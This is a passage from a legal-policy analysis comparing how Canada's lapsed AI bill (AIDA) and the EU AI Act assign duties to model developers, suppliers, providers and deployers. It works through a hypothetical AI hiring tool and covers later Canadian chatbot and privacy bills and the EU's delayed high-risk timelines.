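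BCCLA and the other signatories also objected that the government had mostly consulted businesses. They relied on a letter from Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, who found far fewer meetings in the government's list than the 300 Champagne had claimed. But Perkins believed that most of the meetings had been with academics and think tanks. All four technology companies told him that, as far as they knew, the government had not consulted them before tabling the bill.

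Later events lend the complaint some support on the question of roles. AWS asked for a division between developers and deployers and thought it had got one. Brandusescu said ISED had largely left labour organisations out when drafting the bill, and the amendments gave data workers nothing. This does not prove that the consultation caused either result, but a wider one would probably have raised Shee's point before the government settled its list of roles.

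The Canadian Chamber of Commerce also complained about the process in March 2024. Wylie, a partner at the consultancy Digital Public, wanted the committee to remove AIDA from Bill C-27. She thought no law could sensibly categorise such a general technology without looking at how hospitals, restaurants or bus companies use it. Dividing duties more finely between suppliers and operators would not have met that objection.

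### What became of the division by role

INDU still had the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the session by proroguing Parliament in January 2025, so the House of Commons never voted on the minister's amendments. Evan Solomon, the minister of AI and digital innovation in Mark Carney's government, promised not to reintroduce the AI legislation, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws* reported that the government was considering whether to keep parts of it.

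The role division was a plausible option, and the idea of regulating developers was still under discussion. The Logic reported in February 2026 that some members of the government's AI Strategy Task Force wanted binding requirements for AI developers, while others preferred rules for particular sectors or no new rules at all. On 4 June, Carney released the national strategy, *AI for All*, which promised new legislation, investments and programs over five years, according to Schmitz (2026) in *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming*.

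Two bills followed within a fortnight, and neither restored AIDA's scheme. The Government of Canada (2026) presented Bill C-36, a new private-sector privacy law introduced on 15 June, as a key part of carrying out the strategy. Gowling WLG noted that the bill has provisions on automated decision-making but no standalone AI statute. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told The Logic that the government had yet to explain how it would regulate AI tools themselves.

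Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, is closer to the subject. It would regulate social media, as well as chatbots that are open to the public online and can simulate a sustained human relationship. Sookman (2026) explains that operators of regulated chatbots would have to reduce the risk of harmful content, interrupt a conversation and direct the user to crisis services if the user expressed suicidal thoughts, and stop the chatbot from passing itself off as a person. This last duty resembles section 6 of AIDA.

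The bill's definition of a chatbot mentions "the developer of the system" and "the person that operates the system" separately, but the chatbot duties that Sookman describes fall on operators. If a start-up built a companion app on a lab's model and ran it, the start-up would presumably have those duties. Under the 2023 amendments, the lab might also have had to assess and mitigate the risks before release, if what it supplied counted as a general-purpose system. On chatbots, the government is now closer to what Cohere asked for than to its own earlier position. Sookman praised it for avoiding AIDA's "flawed approach".

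Placing the duties on one party still leaves the problem of identifying that party. Mehta (2026) argued in *Who controls the chatbot?* that who controls a chatbot under Bill C-34 depends on how the service is built. The hosted version of the hiring tool raised much the same problem under AIDA.

INDU has returned to the subject with a study of AI in Canadian industry. It held its last meeting on 16 June 2026 and planned to report in the fall, according to Giuliani (2026).

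On 10 November 2026, a reporter asked Solomon whether Canada had enough safeguards. According to Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, the minister listed the privacy legislation, a planned digital regulator and another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which works on model testing, model evaluation and incident reporting. He also described a proposed Technology Stability Board, through which countries would cooperate on the same tasks. He did not list a law giving separate duties to model developers, suppliers and those managing operations.

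## How the split compares with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives most of its duties to two roles. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. The legal scholar Kaminski (2026) calls the two "developers" and "users". This shorthand is slightly inaccurate, because a company that commissions a tool from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is the provider even though it did not develop the tool.

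AIDA's roles match these only roughly, as the hiring case shows.

| Situation | Role under the amendments | Role under the EU Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A licenses its language model for the tool | Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model, whatever the model is for |
| Vendor B sells the tool | Supplier | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Employer C runs the tool itself | Manager of operations | Deployer |
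| C logs in to a tool that B hosts | Manager of operations, or possibly no role | Deployer |
| C builds the tool for its own use | Manager of operations | Provider and deployer |
| Another firm resells B's tool | Makes the system available, but not first | Distributor, or importer if B is outside the EU |

The fourth row is the most important mismatch. Michael Fekete, a partner at the law firm Osler, pointed out that AIDA had no concept of a user (Lowey, 2024, *Federal legislation to protect Canadians against AI harms could stifle innovation*). An employer that only logged in to B's tool might therefore have had no duties, even though it was the one rejecting applicants. Under the EU Act, C is a deployer wherever the software runs. The Act's duties allow for C's limited control. For example, C has to check input data only to the extent that it controls that data.

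The EU's division of roles has problems too. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) describes AI value chains as already more complex than lawmakers anticipated when writing the Act. They first designed it around the providers of finished systems, then added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT was released during the negotiations.

### The hiring tool under the EU's high-risk rules

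Annex III of the EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so B and C would both have duties, but not until December 2027.

B's duties before release resemble those in section 10 of AIDA. Article 16 requires a provider to manage risks, document the system, design it for human oversight and make it accurate and robust. It also imposes formalities that AIDA lacked, including a quality management system, a conformity assessment, a CE mark and an entry in an EU database. B can do this assessment itself for a hiring tool. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

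The larger difference comes after release, when AIDA gave B no stated duties unless B changed the tool. An EU provider must keep monitoring how its system performs, correct or withdraw it if it does not comply with the Act, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

C's duties under Article 26 are lighter in one respect than those under AIDA, which would have required C to assess the tool's risks, mitigate them and test the mitigation. An EU deployer mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep whatever logs it controls for at least six months. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights, but it mostly covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and certain lenders and insurers. An ordinary private employer would not have to make this assessment.

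The EU, however, entitles applicants to more information. C has to tell them that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and under Article 86 a rejected applicant can ask C to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. C also has to inform its own workers before using such a system on them. AIDA's nearest equivalent was the description on C's website.

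Suppose C discovers that the tool unlawfully ranks disabled applicants too low. Under AIDA, C would have had to mitigate the bias, but it would have had to stop the tool and report the problem only if the harm was serious. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the ban on disability discrimination in employment. C would therefore have to inform B immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. B could then warn its other customers, whereas AIDA did nothing to ensure that B could do so.

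AIDA was stricter about looking for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as data on disability, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the provision creates no obligation to do so, whereas AIDA would have obliged C to look for bias.

### When a customer becomes a provider

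Article 25 of the EU Act makes a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The first rule is stricter than anything in the amendments. In Canada, a firm that rebranded B's tool and resold it unchanged would only have had to pass on the manual and meet any requirements set by regulation. In the EU, it would take on all the provider's duties, although it could arrange by contract for B to carry them out.

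The second rule covers an employer that retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. If B had built in and assessed a retraining feature, C could probably use it and remain a deployer. AIDA's test would have caught more changes, because it required only that a change "could" create different risks. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, list the point at which a modification changes a company's role among the questions under the EU Act that still need careful interpretation.

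Under the EU AI Act, C becomes the provider of the system it altered, and B, the original supplier, stops being its provider. B must still give C the information and technical help that C can reasonably expect. AIDA did not name the party responsible for an altered system or require the original supplier to help.

The third rule can give a small business duties it did not expect. If an employer sets up a general chatbot to screen job applicants, then on the usual reading of Article 25 it has changed the chatbot's purpose and takes on all of B's duties under Article 16. The chatbot's original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. AIDA would have been less demanding, giving the employer the duties of a manager of a general-purpose system, though it is unclear whether the employer's own plans could have made the chatbot high-impact.

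Article 25 also requires a company that supplies a model, tool or service for use in a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. AIDA would have required the model developer to give the system supplier a model card with prescribed contents. The EU Act leaves more to negotiation, but it also covers help that a document can't provide, such as access for testing.

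### General-purpose models and general-purpose systems

AIDA and the EU AI Act both single out general-purpose AI. AIDA put its duties on whoever supplied or ran a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, while the EU Act puts its main duties on the provider of the underlying general-purpose model.

Under Article 53, lab A must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. These duties apply whether lab A licenses the model for hiring or for a video game. They do not include AIDA's requirement to take measures against biased output.

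Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (trying to make it behave in unintended ways), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. AIDA had no comparable tier. Section 7 would have covered both a small company's writing assistant and the most capable chatbot in the world, subject to any distinctions in the regulations.

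Under Canada's proposal, a start-up that built a general chatbot on A's model would have been the first to make a general-purpose system available, so all of section 7 would have applied to it, including the third-party assessment. In the EU, the start-up mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine and that software can detect the chatbot's output as AI-generated. Most of the other duties stay with A, which does not have to hire an outside assessor even above the systemic-risk threshold.

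Fekete warned that a law firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model on its own data might become the system's manager under AIDA and face a long list of tests and third-party audits. The firm would have had to arrange an audit only if it had reason to believe that someone had missed that step, for example because its changes had produced a distinct system that nobody had assessed. But his concern was fair, and the EU has dealt with it more carefully.

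The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If A's model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, the law firm would have to use more than 3 × 10^24 to fine-tune it, which is far more than a law firm would normally use. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model posed systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it did not. A company that exceeds the threshold for a model without systemic risk only has to document its own changes. The one-third rule is crude, since a modification that uses little computing power can remove a model's safeguards, but AIDA had no rule for modified models.

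Under the Commission's guidelines, if a foreign lab has clearly excluded the EU market and another company builds the lab's model into a product sold there anyway, that company is treated as the model's provider. AIDA would have had a similar effect for high-impact systems by making the second company responsible for any section 9 steps that had not been completed.

Open-source developers get more relief under the EU Act than under Canada's proposal, but the exemptions have limits. The Act generally excludes free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. The provider of an open general-purpose model does not have to prepare technical documentation or information for downstream companies if it publishes the model's weights and details of its architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and the exemption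 does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. Article 25 exempts free components from its written-agreement rule unless they are general-purpose models, and it is hard to see how a lab could sign an agreement with every hiring vendor that downloads its model.

### Did AIDA go further than the EU?

Microsoft's Amanda Craig told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in February 2024 that Osler had compared AIDA with the EU Act and found 11 examples of Canada going further. She spoke four months before the final EU text was signed on 13 June 2024. Osler concluded that AIDA would impose material obligations on "a substantially broader range of AI systems and machine learning models" than the EU Act. By August, Lowey was reporting "a dozen or so" important distinctions.

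The final text supports Osler's point about breadth, especially for general-purpose systems. Rachel Curran of Meta told the committee that AIDA's rules for these systems were not tailored to risk and looked more like rules for truly high-impact systems. She was right, and in one respect the rules were stricter than those for high-impact systems, because only general-purpose systems needed a third-party assessment by statute.

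AIDA's high-impact list was also broader than the EU's in places, and Cohere called it "materially broader". Its class for decisions about services covered any service to an individual, while the EU Act lists particular ones, such as credit, life and health insurance, and public benefits. Fekete added that the EU will not classify a system as high-risk unless it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the final text, this is an exception rather than a general requirement. A provider can use it if, for example, its system performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasoning. The exception would probably have covered the autocorrect tool that worried Amazon. It would not cover vendor B's system, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

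Sookman argued in December 2023 that the EU Act, unlike AIDA, did not cover the ranking and moderation of online content. The Act's high-risk list still does not cover them, but a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate their risks and undergo audits. The difference is partly in where each government put the rules. Curran likewise wanted Canada to deal with content in its planned online harms law.

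Sookman also wrote that the EU "does not directly target models themselves". This is no longer true of general-purpose models, which have their own chapter in the final Act. Even at the time, it was hard to reconcile with his account, in the same article, of the duties that negotiators had agreed for those models. The claim still holds for narrower models. If A had supplied a small model that could only score résumés, AIDA's section 9 would have applied to the model directly, whereas the EU Act would apply to it only through A's agreement with B.

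Craig was right that AIDA's criminal penalties stood out. The EU Act relies mainly on administrative fines and creates no prison terms itself, though member states can set their own criminal penalties. However, the EU's maximum fine for breaching the ordinary duties, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, is similar to AIDA's.

AIDA did not go further than the EU Act overall, because it left out several things the Act covers. The EU requires importers and distributors to check that a system has its documents and CE mark. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists them alongside providers and deployers, but AIDA had no such roles. The EU's list of high-risk uses also covers education, critical infrastructure and border control, and its deployers include public authorities. Most importantly, the EU bans some uses outright. If B's tool inferred applicants'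 emotions from video interviews, AIDA would have treated it as high-impact and let B sell it. The EU prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace, and the Commission reads that ban as covering recruitment.

The lawyer Beardwood, in *The Canadian AIDA and the EU AI Act*, concluded that the amendments and the final EU Act were moving closer together. This was true in that both now separated suppliers from those running a system and had rules for general-purpose AI. But AIDA would have placed a much heavier burden on a Canadian chatbot start-up than the EU Act would, and a lighter one on a vendor of hiring tools.

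### Which EU duties apply now

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The delay covers Articles 16, 25 and 26, so neither B nor C currently has the duties described above for the hiring tool. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated.

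Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the Omnibus as more cosmetic than real and argued that it had mostly given the EU more time. That is fair with regard to the division of roles. The main change that applies to both providers and deployers is a softer duty on AI literacy, which now requires them to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than guarantee a particular level of it.

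That duty already applies, as do the original bans and most of the transparency rules. Generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. New bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images took effect the same day. National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that in practice enforcement depends on whether each country has set up its authority.

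Model providers already have duties under Articles 53 and 55, which have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict them or withdraw them from the market, and fine their providers. It alone supervises general-purpose models. Its AI Office also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, so if A made the hiring tool itself, the Commission would generally supervise both the model and the tool. If B, a separate company, made the tool, national authorities would supervise B and C.

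B also has a reason to launch early. If it puts the tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design.
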